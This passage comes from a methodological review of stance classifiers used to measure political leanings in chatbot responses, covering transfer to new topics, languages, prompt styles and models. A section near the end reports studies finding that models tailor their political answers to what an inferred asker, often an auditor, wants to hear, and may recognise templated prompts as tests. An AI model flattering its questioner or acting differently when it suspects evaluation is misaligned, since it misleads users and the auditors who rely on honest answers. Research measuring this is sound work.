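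Reuver and colleagues read the errors and found two common causes. The first was missing background knowledge. BERT labelled a sentence about the Second Amendment right to own a firearm as support for gun control, though anyone who follows the American debate would recognise it as opposition. The second was a stance towards something related to the target. A sentence about the higher death rate in shootings with high-capacity magazines is against gun violence and so for gun control, but BERT labelled it "against". The argument that innocent people will die is used for gun control, but against abortion and the death penalty.

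Both problems could easily arise with AI regulation. For example, "Licensing would hand the whole industry to three giant companies" argues against regulation and is hostile to big companies. On many other topics, such hostility goes with support for regulation, so a classifier trained on those topics could score the sentence as supportive.

In five of its ten repetitions, the larger BERT labelled everything in one of the eight held-out topics "no argument", which amounts to 5 failures in 80 training runs. The repetitions differed only in their random starting point. A researcher who trains a classifier once and checks only the average could miss such a failure.

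### Guessing the stance without the target

A classifier can often predict the stance without using the target, for instance because angry texts in its training data are mostly "against". The word-based classifier trained on all eight topics associated "morality" with "against" and the name of an anti-abortion website with "no argument". When it was trained on abortion alone, its most useful words, such as "babies" and "conception", had no apparent overlap with those for all eight topics. Reuver and colleagues suspect that BERT also relies more on topic words than on the language of argument. They cite work by Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues that traced BERT's performance on new topics to words such as "gun" and "criminal".

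Schiller, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020), in *Stance Detection Benchmark*, tested for reliance on cue words by altering texts in ways that should leave the stance intact. They used ten stance datasets, from tweets to news articles, and compared BERT models trained on one dataset each with a model that had first learned a set of general language tasks and then trained on all ten. They made three changes to the test texts:

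- **Spelling:** they swapped two letters in one word and replaced a letter in another.
- **Negation:** they added the empty phrase "false is not true" to each sentence.
- **Paraphrase:** they translated the text into German and back by machine.

| Test texts | Trained on one dataset, macro F1 | Trained on all ten, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Spelling errors | 0.56 | 0.58 |
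| Added negation | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Paraphrase | 0.60 | 0.64 |

Adding a negation unrelated to any target removed the whole advantage of training on ten datasets. The classifier had probably learned to treat the word "not" as a cue for "against". Two typing errors in each input could also reverse a label. For the target "School Day Should Be Extended", the classifier correctly labelled "So much easier for parents!" as support, but switched to opposition when the words were misspelt.

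The paraphrases had the smallest effect, even though a manual check found that only 63% of them kept the original meaning. On three datasets the figure was between 36% and 44%, but the score of the model trained on all ten datasets fell by only about 6% there. This fits the view of Schiller and colleagues that the labels depended mainly on certain words, but it doesn't prove that the classifier ignored meaning, because a paraphrase can lose a detail without changing the stance.

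Texts with two targets provide a more direct test. *Stay Tuned* (Griswold, Robbins and Pollard, 2025) studied tweets about Joe Biden and Donald Trump from the 2020 election. Two people scored each tweet's stance on each candidate from −1 to 1. Of the test tweets, 250 named only Biden, 250 named only Trump and 126 named both. If a tweet praises one candidate and attacks the other, a classifier that ignores the target gives it the same score for both and must be wrong about at least one of them.

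SiEBERT, a classifier trained to detect sentiment, had a correlation of 0.54 with the human scores on tweets that named only Biden. It had no information about the target, but the tone of a tweet about one politician usually reflects the stance toward that politician. On tweets that named both candidates, the small classifiers did worse, and some of their scores were negatively correlated with the human ones. GPT-4o, prompted with the candidate's name, did best throughout, with a correlation of about 0.78. When prompted only for sentiment, GPT models also did relatively poorly, especially on tweets that named both candidates.

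Anyone with a stance classifier can run two similar checks. The first is to remove the target from the input, retrain, and see how far the macro F1 falls. If it hardly falls, the test data can be labelled without the target, so a good score on them is no evidence that the classifier uses it. The second, which needs no human labels, is to reverse the target, for example from "AI should be regulated" to "AI should not be regulated", and count how many "for" and "against" labels switch, which should be nearly all of them.

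### From human text to model responses

People wrote almost all the texts in these experiments, and most were a sentence or a tweet long. Model responses differ from these texts in ways that could make transfer easier or harder.

Language model outputs contain few typing errors, so the spelling result matters less for them. They also respond to a prompt whose target the researcher knows, whereas human posts often leave the target unstated. A response about gun control is more likely than a tweet to explain how the Second Amendment is relevant, which reduces the need for background knowledge.

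The length and balance of chatbot responses, however, make transfer harder. Schiller and colleagues cut every input to 100 word pieces, but a chatbot may introduce the debate in its first hundred words and not state its view until the last paragraph. A response that presents both sides also contains cue words for both, much like a tweet that names two candidates. A classifier that relies on such words could assign the response to whichever side uses more of them, or to the side whose vocabulary is closer to that of its training topics.

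Model responses also make it easier for a classifier to guess the stance from the topic alone, because the evaluated models may nearly all lean the same way on an issue. Faulborn and colleagues' test did not rule out this shortcut. Researchers can check for it by holding out some topics from the responses they have already labelled, but they should group the prompts by issue first, because holding out one statement about abortion while training on another doesn't test a new topic.

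### Differences between topics in newer systems

BERT dates from 2018, and current models know far more about political debates, but a recent test still found differences between issues. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* used GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.6-27B to label 200 documents from a language model's training data for stance on eight policy issues. The study's two annotators had already labelled the same documents. The prompt defined each issue and gave examples of support and opposition, so neither model needed training on the task.

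Both reached a macro F1 of 0.81. These are the results by issue, ordered by how well the two annotators agreed:

| Policy issue | Annotators' kappa | GPT-5.4-mini, precision | Qwen3.6-27B, precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | 0.89 | 79% | 85% |
| Restrictive migration policy | 0.80 | 86% | 84% |
| Liberal economic policy | 0.70 | 73% | 73% |
| Law and order | 0.66 | 69% | 69% |
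| Expanded social welfare | 0.62 | 77% | 77% |
| Liberal society | 0.55 | 83% | 75% |
| Open foreign policy | 0.54 | 80% | 77% |
| Restrictive financial policy | 0.48 | 72% | 77% |

Precision ranged across issues from 69% to 86% for GPT-5.4-mini, the model the researchers went on to use, and from 69% to 85% for Qwen. Both were least precise on law and order, where the annotators' agreement was about average, so human disagreement doesn't fully explain the differences. The exact ranking of issues is unreliable because only 26 to 68 of the 200 documents took a side on any one issue, so each figure could be off by ten points or more. The documents were also mostly web text rather than model responses. Even so, the results are a good reason not to assume that a strong overall score applies equally to every issue.

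Puschmann and Meyer (2026) compared models on news articles about climate policies and movements, using 36,320 human coding decisions. Small models were good enough for simpler labelling tasks, but large language models did better on stance when given suitable instructions. All the articles concerned the climate, so the study shows that large models have an advantage on a difficult task but not that they transfer successfully to new topics.

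### More training topics

Adding topics to the training data should make topic-specific words less useful to the classifier and general ones more useful. The results are mixed. Five of the ten datasets used by Schiller and colleagues keep the test topics out of that dataset's own training data. These are the macro F1 scores for four of them:

| Test dataset | Random guessing | BERT, trained on this dataset | With general language tasks first | With the other nine datasets as well |
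|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web arguments (two classes) | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Political forum posts (three classes) | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Claims from Wikipedia (two classes) | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Debate websites (two classes) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The nine extra datasets raised the score on forum posts and Wikipedia claims, made little difference on web arguments, and slightly lowered the score on debate websites. The gains may not come from better transfer, because some of the datasets cover the same topics, including abortion and gun control. A topic held out of one dataset could therefore still appear in the training data through another.

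Reuver, Verberne and Fokkens (2024), in *Investigating the Robustness of Modelling Decisions for Few-Shot Cross-Topic Stance Detection*, tested whether the number of topics in the training data affects the score. They preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and experimental plans before running the experiments. They trained RoBERTa on 100 examples from each of seven datasets in turn. Each set of 100 examples covered between about five and 80 topics, and they found no clear relationship between the number of topics and the score.

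This is weak evidence against variety, because the datasets also differed in their sources, wording and number of classes. Varying the topics within one dataset gives a better comparison. Reuver and colleagues cite such an experiment by Arakelyan and colleagues, who chose a small training sample to cover diverse topics. This sample gave an F1 of 0.83 on the debate-website data, against 0.77 for a random sample, and 0.57 against 0.42 on the forum posts. When the labelling budget is fixed, it therefore makes sense to spread the labels over many issues, though this doesn't guarantee that the classifier will work on a new one.

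### Naming the target and changing the question

The classifier should receive the target together with the response. Otherwise, the input doesn't specify which of two possible targets to score. Reimers and colleagues built a version of BERT that takes the topic as part of its input, and classifiers based on natural language inference include the target in the hypothesis.

Including the target doesn't ensure that the classifier uses it. *Stay Tuned* tests a small DeBERTa classifier that compares each tweet with a hypothesis about a candidate. Without further training, it still struggled when a tweet named both candidates. A full statement such as "abortion should be legal" is probably a better target than the single word "abortion", because it specifies what a supporting text would be for. Reuver and colleagues note that their best results came from datasets with formal proposals as targets,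 and that one of the weaker datasets used one-word topics. Those datasets also differed in other ways, so the targets may not be the reason.

Another proposal is to have the classifier read two texts and decide whether they take the same side, instead of labelling a single text "for" or "against". Since the two texts share a topic, the classifier might depend less on knowing which words each side uses. To score a response this way, a researcher would compare it with a text whose stance is known. In the preregistered study, this made no meaningful difference overall on new topics with two classes, with an average F1 of 0.54 against 0.55 for ordinary labels. Earlier results may also have been too optimistic. On one dataset of such pairs, the best F1 on a new topic fell from 0.74 in an early version with more overlap between training and test data to 0.62 in later work with a stricter split.

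### Training on language inference first

Training on natural language inference before stance might also help on new topics. The general language tasks in the table above, which included inference, raised the score on Wikipedia claims from 0.53 to 0.71 but slightly lowered it on web arguments. The preregistered study also found uneven effects. When RoBERTa read the text and target together, prior training on inference raised the average F1 for ordinary stance labels on new topics only from 0.53 to 0.54. For the same-side task, the average rose from 0.54 to 0.62. Both comparisons cover the datasets with two classes, where random guessing scores about 0.50.

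*Political DEBATE* (2024) extends this idea by taking classifiers already trained on general inference and training them further on political text. The training data contains more than 200,000 English political documents, each paired with a hypothesis such as "The author of this text supports" a certain policy. The models have at most 435 million parameters, so they run on a laptop. In the project's tests, they labelled stance more accurately than much larger language models of the time.

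These tests are easier than classifying opinions on a new issue. The training data excluded the test hypotheses but not necessarily their topics, so a classifier could have been trained on support for one politician and tested on support for another. The researchers also removed documents where GPT-4 or GPT-4o disagreed with the human label, which probably discarded many ambiguous texts along with the mislabelled ones.

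A third reservation is that the collection draws on sources such as social media, news articles, congressional newsletters and legislation, which read quite differently from the chatbot responses an opinion study has to score. The researchers also recommend further training on labelled examples when documents are longer than a couple of paragraphs, as many responses are. Political DEBATE is a sensible starting point for a new English-language issue, but it needs checking on responses about that issue.

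### A few labels for each new topic

The most dependable remedy is to label some responses on the new topic, though the evidence differs on how many a small classifier needs. Political DEBATE tested two models on recognising tweets that play down the danger of COVID-19. The smaller model largely failed without examples, but after training on 25 labelled tweets, both models matched or exceeded the human benchmark, an F1 of 0.87.

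*Stay Tuned* reports less encouraging results. The researchers trained separate classifiers for Biden and Trump, each on 200 hand-scored tweets, and the small models did not improve significantly. DeBERTa did improve after training on thousands of tweets by members of Congress, which the researchers labelled automatically by assuming that politicians support their own party's candidate. In a hand-scored sample, these labels correlated with the human scores at 0.87. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o gained more from training on the 200 hand-scored tweets, but prompting GPT-4o with four examples often worked nearly as well.

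Griswold and colleagues call the training on politicians' tweets "cross-target", but the candidates were the same in training and testing, while the source of the labels and the people who wrote the tweets differed. Their success therefore doesn't show that a classifier trained on opinions about Biden would work on opinions about Trump, let alone that one trained on gun control would work on AI regulation. Similar automatic labels are also hard to produce for chatbots, because chatbots belong to no party.

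Whatever the training method, the first labels on a new topic are best used to test the classifier. Labeling fifty responses would cost about $50 at the rate estimated earlier for two annotators. If all fifty take a side and the classifier gets only a third of them right, as BERT did with arguments for abortion, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal the failure. The sample should include responses from both sides, because overall accuracy can hide errors like BERT's on abortion, which would reverse a score. If the classifier fails, the fifty responses can be used as training examples, but a fresh sample is then needed to test the retrained classifier.

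## Transfer to new languages

A new language changes nearly all of the words that a stance classifier relies on, many more than a new topic does. Suppose a researcher has labelled 1,000 of a chatbot's English responses about rent caps and wants to know whether its German responses express a different view. With no labelled German responses, the researcher has to score the German text using the English labels.

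### Borrowing labels from another language

The simplest method is direct transfer, which means fine-tuning a multilingual model on the English responses and running it on the German ones without further training. XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual version of RoBERTa pretrained on 100 languages, can often apply what it learned from labels in one language to another. This goes wrong if the pretraining data included little text in the new language, or if the model's scores depend on the language of a response instead of its argument.

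The researcher could also translate the German responses and score them with an English classifier. *Beyond the Headlines* (2024), a study of Spanish news about women's employment, translated its articles because its software relied on English. But translation can change a stance. German has a verb form for reporting other people's claims, so "Der Mietendeckel habe vielen Mietern geholfen" means that, according to someone, the rent cap helped many tenants. A translation that drops "according to someone" turns a neutral report into an argument for the cap.

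Translation errors can also affect some political views more than others. *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (2025) tested this on European Parliament texts in 21 languages (420 translation directions). *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) used the same kind of data and found that language models translate a party's texts worse when they assign those texts a low probability. This probably affects chatbot responses less than speeches, because chatbots tend to write text to which language models assign a high probability.

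The remaining method is to translate the labelled English examples and train a German classifier on them. This takes far less translation, because the training examples are usually a small fraction of the responses to be scored. The classifier scores the German responses in their original wording, but it is trained on translated English. The training examples may never mention the *Mietpreisbremse*, Germany's existing limit on rents in new leases, which a German response would probably discuss. If translation changes the stance of a training example, its label also becomes wrong.

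### A left–right classifier in four languages

In *Multilingual Coarse Political Stance Classification of Media*, España-Bonet (2023) used direct transfer to ask where ChatGPT and Google's Bard would stand politically if they were newspapers. As in Liu and colleagues' study, each training article took the label of its outlet, in this case left or right according to rating sites such as AllSides and Media Bias/Fact Check. The collection covered 47 American, 12 German and 38 Spanish newspapers. After España-Bonet removed topics such as sport and balanced left and right, about 361,000 English, 62,000 German and 138,000 Spanish articles remained for training.

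España-Bonet fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa on each language separately and once on all three. On held-back articles from the same newspapers, every version had an accuracy of at least 95.9%, and the German one reached 99.2%. The harder test used newspapers absent from training, including two in Catalan, for which there was no training data at all. These are the shares of articles that each classifier labelled left:

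| Newspaper and its rating | Trained on the paper's own language | Trained on English only | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slate (English, left) | 82% | 82% | 81% |
| The National Pulse (English, right) | 11% | 11% | 7% |
| My Heimat (German, left) | 87% | 67% | 65% |
| Preußische Allgemeine Zeitung (German, right) | 71% | 42% | 65% |
| Mundo Obrero (Spanish, left) | 55% | – | 61% |
| El Diestro (Spanish, right) | 12% | – | 19% |
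| VilaWeb (Catalan, left) | – | 95% | 65% |
| Diari de Tarragona (Catalan, right) | – | 84% | 13% |

The German classifier had the best score on familiar newspapers but placed a right-wing newspaper on the left. España-Bonet attributes this error to the small number of German sources. España-Bonet had removed headers and footers to stop the classifier from learning each paper's style instead of its politics, but with only 12 newspapers, a classifier can still do so.

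The English classifier put both German newspapers on the correct side, but only narrowly. The classifier trained on all three languages labelled 65% of the articles in each as left-leaning, so it could not tell them apart. España-Bonet concludes that the language of the articles affected the labels more than their stance did. The same classifier separated the Catalan newspapers well, probably because it had trained on Spanish, a closely related language. The English classifier placed both Catalan newspapers on the left.

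España-Bonet then asked the chatbots for newspaper articles on 101 subjects, from abortion to Rafa Nadal, in all four languages. The classifiers had no neutral class, so they labelled even sports articles left or right. They classified ChatGPT's August 2023 articles as nearly balanced in English and Spanish, but 99–100% left in German. For its May articles, the English classifier labelled 26% of those in English as left, 60% of those in German and 87% of those in Catalan. España-Bonet takes this to indicate that ChatGPT's stance depends on the language.

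The newspaper results make that conclusion doubtful for Catalan. The English classifier labelled 84% of the articles in a right-wing Catalan newspaper left, so its figure of 87% for ChatGPT is almost no evidence of ChatGPT's leaning. The classifiers also disagreed about identical texts. For one set of Bard's Spanish articles, the Spanish classifier labelled 74% left and the three-language classifier 35%. For ChatGPT's English articles from August, the English classifier labelled 54% left and the three-language classifier 85%. These gaps of about 30 and 40 points are as large as many of the differences between languages that the classifiers were supposed to measure.

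The German result has some independent support. Bard's answers to the Political Compass Test were further left on economics in German (−8.00) than in the other three languages (−5.75 to −6.75). However, this is a different kind of test, and the 2023 versions of both chatbots are long out of date.

### How much accuracy a new language costs

España-Bonet's test shows which side a whole newspaper falls on, but not how often the classifier is right about a single text. In *X-Stance*, Vamvas and Sennrich (2020) measured this with 67,000 comments by Swiss election candidates on a voting advice website. Each candidate had answered a political question with yes, rather yes, rather no or no, and could add a comment. The answers served as labels, so the comments needed no manual annotation. They fine-tuned multilingual BERT on German and French comments, together with the questions, and kept all the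 Italian comments for testing.

| Test comments | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| German, familiar questions | 0.77 |
| French, familiar questions | 0.77 |
| Italian, familiar questions | 0.70 |
| German and French, new questions on familiar topics | 0.68 |
| German and French, new topics | 0.70 |

Moving to Italian therefore lowered the classifier's score about as much as moving to a new topic did. It still scored much higher in Italian than a program that always gave the most common answer to each question, which scored 0.59. There were too few Italian comments on new topics to test both changes together, though an opinion study that adds languages and issues at the same time would face both.

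French scores matched German scores with about a third as many training comments, which suggests that training on each language improved results in the other. Translating only the questions into English raised the Italian score from 0.70 to 0.72 and made little difference elsewhere. This takes little work to try, because a study has few questions and many responses.

Losses would probably be larger in other languages, because Italian is close to French, all the candidates were discussing the same Swiss questions, and the task had no neutral class. However, some comments hardly reveal the candidate's answer, which lowers the scores in every language. For example, one candidate who favoured longer shopping hours wrote only that Sunday should remain a day of rest.

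*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) tested more distant languages on a related task, using classifiers trained on English to recognise when a language model makes things up. One detector's AUC on questions about capital cities fell by more than 19% in German, 29% in Hindi, 26% in Bengali and 34% in Urdu. Training on all the languages together brought it to within three points of a detector trained on the test language alone. The percentages don't carry over to stance, because this detector uses a model's internal attention patterns rather than the text it writes, but labels in the target language probably help with stance too.

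Current stance detection methods still use labelled texts in the new language. *Rationale-Guided Knowledge Distillation for Cross-Lingual Stance Detection* (2026) transfers from German to French and from Spanish to Catalan, using around 500 labelled texts in each new language. For an opinion study that can collect a few hundred labels per language, multilingual training is better than translation because it avoids translation errors and trains the classifier on the wording of responses in that language. España-Bonet's German result suggests that the added texts must come from varied sources.

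Large language models reduce the need for training labels, but their accuracy can be uneven. In 2023, *Automated stance detection in complex topics and small languages* found ChatGPT promising for classifying stance in Estonian news about immigration, even when it was given no examples. *Read Between the Lines* (2025) tested newer models on political news in Bangla. Most recognised criticism of the government well but had trouble with neutral articles, and tended to label ambiguous ones as leaning towards the government. If they scored chatbot responses the same way, a balanced chatbot would look pro-government in Bangla.

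### Sixty issues in English and Chinese

Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, checked their classifier in both languages they compared. They took 30 issues about China from American news and 30 about the United States from Chinese news. They combined these with 100 writing requests from *IssueBench*, such as a letter or the plot of a novel, in three framings and two languages. They gave the resulting 36,000 prompts to GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3.

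A prompted judge labelled the responses. To choose it, Lim and Röttger drew 250 English and 250 Chinese responses at random. Two trained annotators per language applied the *IssueBench* labels, from "only pro" to "only con" plus refusals, and a third annotator settled disagreements. Agreement was almost equal, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77 in English and 0.76 in Chinese. The researchers then tested six candidate judges against these labels. These are the macro F1 scores of four, with all six labels and with the stances merged into pro, neutral and con:

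| Judge | Six labels, English | Six labels, Chinese | Merged, English | Merged, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

With merged labels, Grok was the best of the six judges in English and the worst in Chinese. A researcher with only English labels could have chosen Grok and then used it to compare the two languages, even though it performed much worse in Chinese. Lim and Röttger chose Gemini, which did about equally well in both. The scores are imprecise because there were only 250 responses per language. Gemini's English score of 0.81 has a 95% interval from 0.67 to 0.89, so a moderate difference between the languages could have gone unnoticed.

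The differences in stance were large. The published distributions give these scores, calculated as the share of responses for the issue minus the share against:

| Evaluated model | China issues, English | China issues, Chinese | US issues, English | US issues, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.22 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.3 | −0.28 | −0.11 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.18 | 0.23 | −0.06 | −0.14 |
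| Qwen3 | −0.14 | 0.28 | −0.06 | −0.16 |

All four models wrote more favourably about the China issues in Chinese, and three of them moved from negative to positive. If the judge scored all Chinese text as more positive, that could explain the small rises for GPT-4o-mini and Llama on the US issues, but not the whole pattern, because DeepSeek and Qwen became more negative about those issues in Chinese. The judge could also have a political lean that changes with the language. Macro F1 would not show this because it doesn't record the direction of errors. If the judge's average stance on the 500 labelled responses matches the annotators' in both languages, such a lean is unlikely to be large.

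Lim and Röttger also compared the effect of the prompt language with the effect of the country where a model was developed. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions of stances are identical. The average divergence was 0.066 for language and 0.056 for origin, a small but statistically significant difference. Any difference in how the judge scores English and Chinese text would increase the language figure but not the origin figure, which comes from comparisons within one language. The finding that language has a larger effect than origin is therefore less certain than the finding that language has an effect.

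### Where a gap between languages comes from

A measured gap between two languages can come from the evaluated model, if it writes different things in each, or from the classifier, if its errors differ between them. For example, a classifier that misses more of the supportive responses in German than in English produces a gap even when the model is equally supportive in both. The scores alone can't distinguish the two causes. Human labels in both languages can, but labels in English alone can't, however many there are. If annotators find the same gap in a random sample of responses, it comes from the evaluated model, and if they find none, it comes from the classifier.

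The annotators also need a common standard, or differences in how they label may cause the gap. Lim and Röttger used the same guidelines in both languages. Having some bilingual people label responses in both languages would be a further check.

Studies of many languages are the most exposed to differences in how well a classifier works from one language to another. *Bias Beyond Borders* (Nadeem, Seth and colleagues, 2026) scored responses to the Political Compass Test in 33 languages. It used a classifier to assign each response a level of agreement, then multiplied the classifier's confidence by 10 for a strong answer or 5 for a moderate one. A strong agreement scores 9 at a confidence of 0.9 but only 6 at 0.6. If the classifier is less confident in Amharic than in English, the evaluated model will look more moderate in Amharic even if its answers mean the same in both languages. The study's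 confidence intervals reflect variation between responses, not this error.

Some gaps between languages are real, since they appear even when models choose from fixed answers, which need no classifier. When Barmettler put the Swiss referenda to models in German, French, Italian and Romansh, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 98% of them, but Mistral did so on only half. Mistral voted Yes on 17% in German and 82% in Romansh, but the Romansh figure excludes the 42% of questions it refused. Counting those refusals as No would lower the figure to about 48%. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025), by contrast, found few differences across five languages, so a gap can't be assumed or ruled out in advance.

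A control language can rule out some explanations. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) found that all eleven models moved towards China's side when the questions were in Mandarin instead of English. In Portuguese, the control language, the average shift was a seventh as large. A general weakness in languages other than English would have affected Portuguese too, so it can't explain most of the Mandarin shift, but a problem specific to Mandarin still could.

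In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) trained a small separate classifier for each combination of model, language and topic, so they did not need labels from another language. Eleven models each wrote ten passages for, ten against and ten neutral on each of 14 topics in each of 16 languages. The researchers trained each classifier on the "for" and "against" passages, using the prompts to label them, and then used it to place the neutral passages between the two sides. Language and its interactions explained 62% of the systematic variation in those positions, while the choice of model and its interactions explained 12%. However, 88% of all the variation was between differently worded prompts within the same combination.

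This design removes one uncertainty but adds another. If a model's "against" arguments are milder in Thai than in English, the same neutral text will score closer to "against" in Thai. The researchers checked their scores against human raters in four of the 16 languages. For single passages, the scores correlated with each rater's at only 0.31 to 0.37, while the human raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.64. For topic averages, which the conclusions are based on, the correlation with human raters was between 0.51 and 0.77.

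Translating the prompts may also create a gap between languages, and labelling the responses doesn't reveal it. Lim and Röttger found the largest language effect for "Chinese foreign influence campaigns", a phrase that suggests covert manipulation in English and may sound more neutral in Chinese. Amayuelas and colleagues estimated the effect of wording by swapping near-synonyms in the prompts, which moved the neutral position by 0.16, compared with 0.28 for changing the language. Using two independent translations of each prompt would show how much of a gap depends on the translator's choice of words.

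## Transfer to new prompt styles and newer models

Within one language and topic, researchers can elicit an opinion by asking the evaluated model for an essay, asking it a blunt question, or having it reply to a social media post. Like a change of language, a change of prompt style can shift the score because the model takes a different position or because the classifier makes more mistakes.

### Separating the two effects

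To tell the two apart, annotators have to label a random sample of responses within each style. Suppose a classifier trained on essays about the rent cap also has to score short chat replies, and annotators label 200 responses of each kind:

| Style | Labels from | For | Against | Neutral | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | Annotators | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0.20 |
| Essays | Classifier | 104 | 62 | 34 | 0.21 |
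| Chat replies | Annotators | 70 | 40 | 90 | 0.15 |
| Chat replies | Classifier | 100 | 36 | 64 | 0.32 |

The model's support for the cap is 0.11 higher in chat than in essays according to the classifier's labels, but 0.05 lower according to the annotators' labels. The classifier overstates support by 0.01 on essays and by 0.17 on chat replies, where it labels many neutral answers "for". The difference between these errors adds 0.16 to the gap the classifier measures between chat and essays.

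A sample of this size measures the classifier's error much more precisely than the model's change of position. The annotators' gap of 0.05 has a margin of error of about 0.16 because it compares two different sets of responses. The classifier's contribution compares two labels for the same response, so its margin is only about 0.06 if the classifier mislabels no more responses than the totals require. 400 labels can therefore show that the classifier isn't safe to use on chat replies, but are too few to establish whether the model's position changed.

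### When the evaluated model answers differently

Fixed-choice questionnaires, which need no classifier, give the clearest evidence that the evaluated model itself reacts to the prompt. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave the Political Compass Test and two sets of Pew survey questions to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They varied only a short opening sentence about who was asking, and collected 30,990 responses. For the 500 Pew items that most divide Americans by party, they checked whether each model's answers were closer to those of Democrats or of Republicans:

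| Person asking | Items on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% |
| "A progressive Democrat" | 85–93% |
| "A conservative Republican" | 14–43% |

All six models moved past the midpoint for the conservative asker. When the asker was a university researcher auditing AI, the results stayed within five percentage points of those for an asker whose identity was not stated.

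Törnberg and Schimmel suspect that the models by default treat the asker as an academic auditor and lean towards what such a person would like to hear. When they asked the models which answer the asker wanted, without stating the asker's identity, the models named the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time, compared with 87% for the progressive asker and 19% for the conservative one. In a separate test, 94% of the models' descriptions of the likely asker mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic.

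The shift between askers is well established, but this explanation of the default lean is less certain. A model could name the same option as its own answer and as the asker's preference simply because it treats that option as correct, and Törnberg and Schimmel warn that such reports may not reveal what drives the answers. They also point out that the models furthest left by default moved furthest right for the conservative asker, with a correlation of 0.80. But they tested only six models, and some correlation would appear anyway if every model ended up in roughly the same place for a conservative asker, because those that started further left would have further to move.

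Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, found that prompt style had a large effect in free text. The study compared two sets of 2,700 prompts on six topics. One set inserted a phrase naming the topic into fixed templates, like those of *IssueBench*. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the other set, using real users' prompts as examples. Both sets included requests for a piece of writing, information and the chatbot's opinion, and each prompt was neutral or took one of two sides. Three prompted judges scored the answers from −2 to +2, by majority vote.

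GPT-5.4 mini's average answers to neutral prompts were 0.48 points from the midpoint with template prompts and 0.07 with model-written ones. Climate change and the war in Ukraine account for 85% of the gap between the two prompt sets. The gap averaged about 1.1 points on those two topics and about 0.1 on the other four. For neutral writing requests about climate change, the average was −1.56 (strongly towards urgent action) with templates and −0.06 with model-written prompts.

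Chalkidis traces most of this to the inserted phrases. Each phrase has to name its topic and fit every template, and the result often hints at a side. For example, "The climate change and the appropriate policy response" suggests that a response is needed. Part of the model's apparent lean was therefore a reaction to a leading question. Results for prompts that openly took a side also differed between the two sets, by 0.41 points on average, but in no consistent direction.

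Scores also depended on the kind of request. When model-written prompts took the side against urgent climate action, the average score was 1.00 for writing requests, −0.02 for requests for information and −0.14 for requests for opinions. Writing a one-sided essay on request is following an instruction, which differs from volunteering the same view in answer to a question. If a study mixes writing requests with questions, its score will depend on the proportion of each.

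Templates may also change a model's answers if the model recognises them as a test. Human annotators ranked the model-written prompts as almost exactly as lifelike as real ones and the templates as clearly less so. Language models distinguished the templates from real prompts more sharply than people did, but Chalkidis did not test whether this changed their answers.

### Reading answers in an unfamiliar format

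The judges may also have contributed to the gap in that study. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.91 on answers to templates and 0.82 on answers to model-written prompts. Chalkidis attributes the lower agreement to more hedging in those answers. If the judges too readily call hedged answers neutral, they would make the answers to model-written prompts look more neutral than they are. This is unlikely to explain a gap of 1.5 points on a scale that is four points wide, but agreement between judges can't rule it out, since all three could make the same mistake.

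Classifiers cannot score some formats at all, such as the single-number answers that Faulborn and colleagues had to score by rule. Smaller differences between formats are harder to detect, and a check in *Whose Side Are You On?* shows how many labels are needed to detect them. The study's benchmark, WorldPOLL, contains 4,600 posts by politicians from 23 countries. The evaluated model writes a direct reply to each post and, separately, a comment to go with a quotation of it. A prompted judge, Gemma-3-27B, then labels both texts for stance.

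For the check, annotators looked at the judge's labels for 35 posts. They found 31 of the 35 direct replies correctly labelled and 28 of the 35 quote comments:

| Format | Correct | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reply | 31 of 35 | 89% | 74–95% |
| Quote comment | 28 of 35 | 80% | 64–90% |

The two intervals overlap almost completely. A paired test is more sensitive because both formats used the same posts, but its result depends on whether the judge mislabelled the same posts in both formats. Even in the most favourable case, where every post with a wrongly labelled reply also had a wrongly labelled comment, the p-value is 0.25. Thirty-five cases are therefore too few to show whether the judge is less accurate on quote comments or equally accurate on both formats. If the true accuracies were 89% and 80%, a study would need about 280 responses in each format for an 80%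 chance of detecting the difference.

Both figures may also be too high, because the annotators saw the judge's label before deciding whether it was right. People tend to accept a plausible label they would not have chosen themselves, particularly when the text is ambiguous. Having annotators label the responses without seeing the judge's label avoids this and takes little more time.

### A classifier on another model's writing

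Changing the evaluated model poses the same problem, because a newer model may express the same position in different words. Sheng and colleagues did an early check in 2020 with their regard classifier, which they had trained on GPT-2 sentences. They ran it on answers from DialoGPT, a chatbot built on GPT-2, to questions such as "What was Molly known for?" Three annotators labelled each of 200 answers, and 168 had a majority label of negative, neutral or positive. On those 168, the classifier's labels had a Spearman correlation of 0.66 with the human labels (1 means that both put the texts in the same order).

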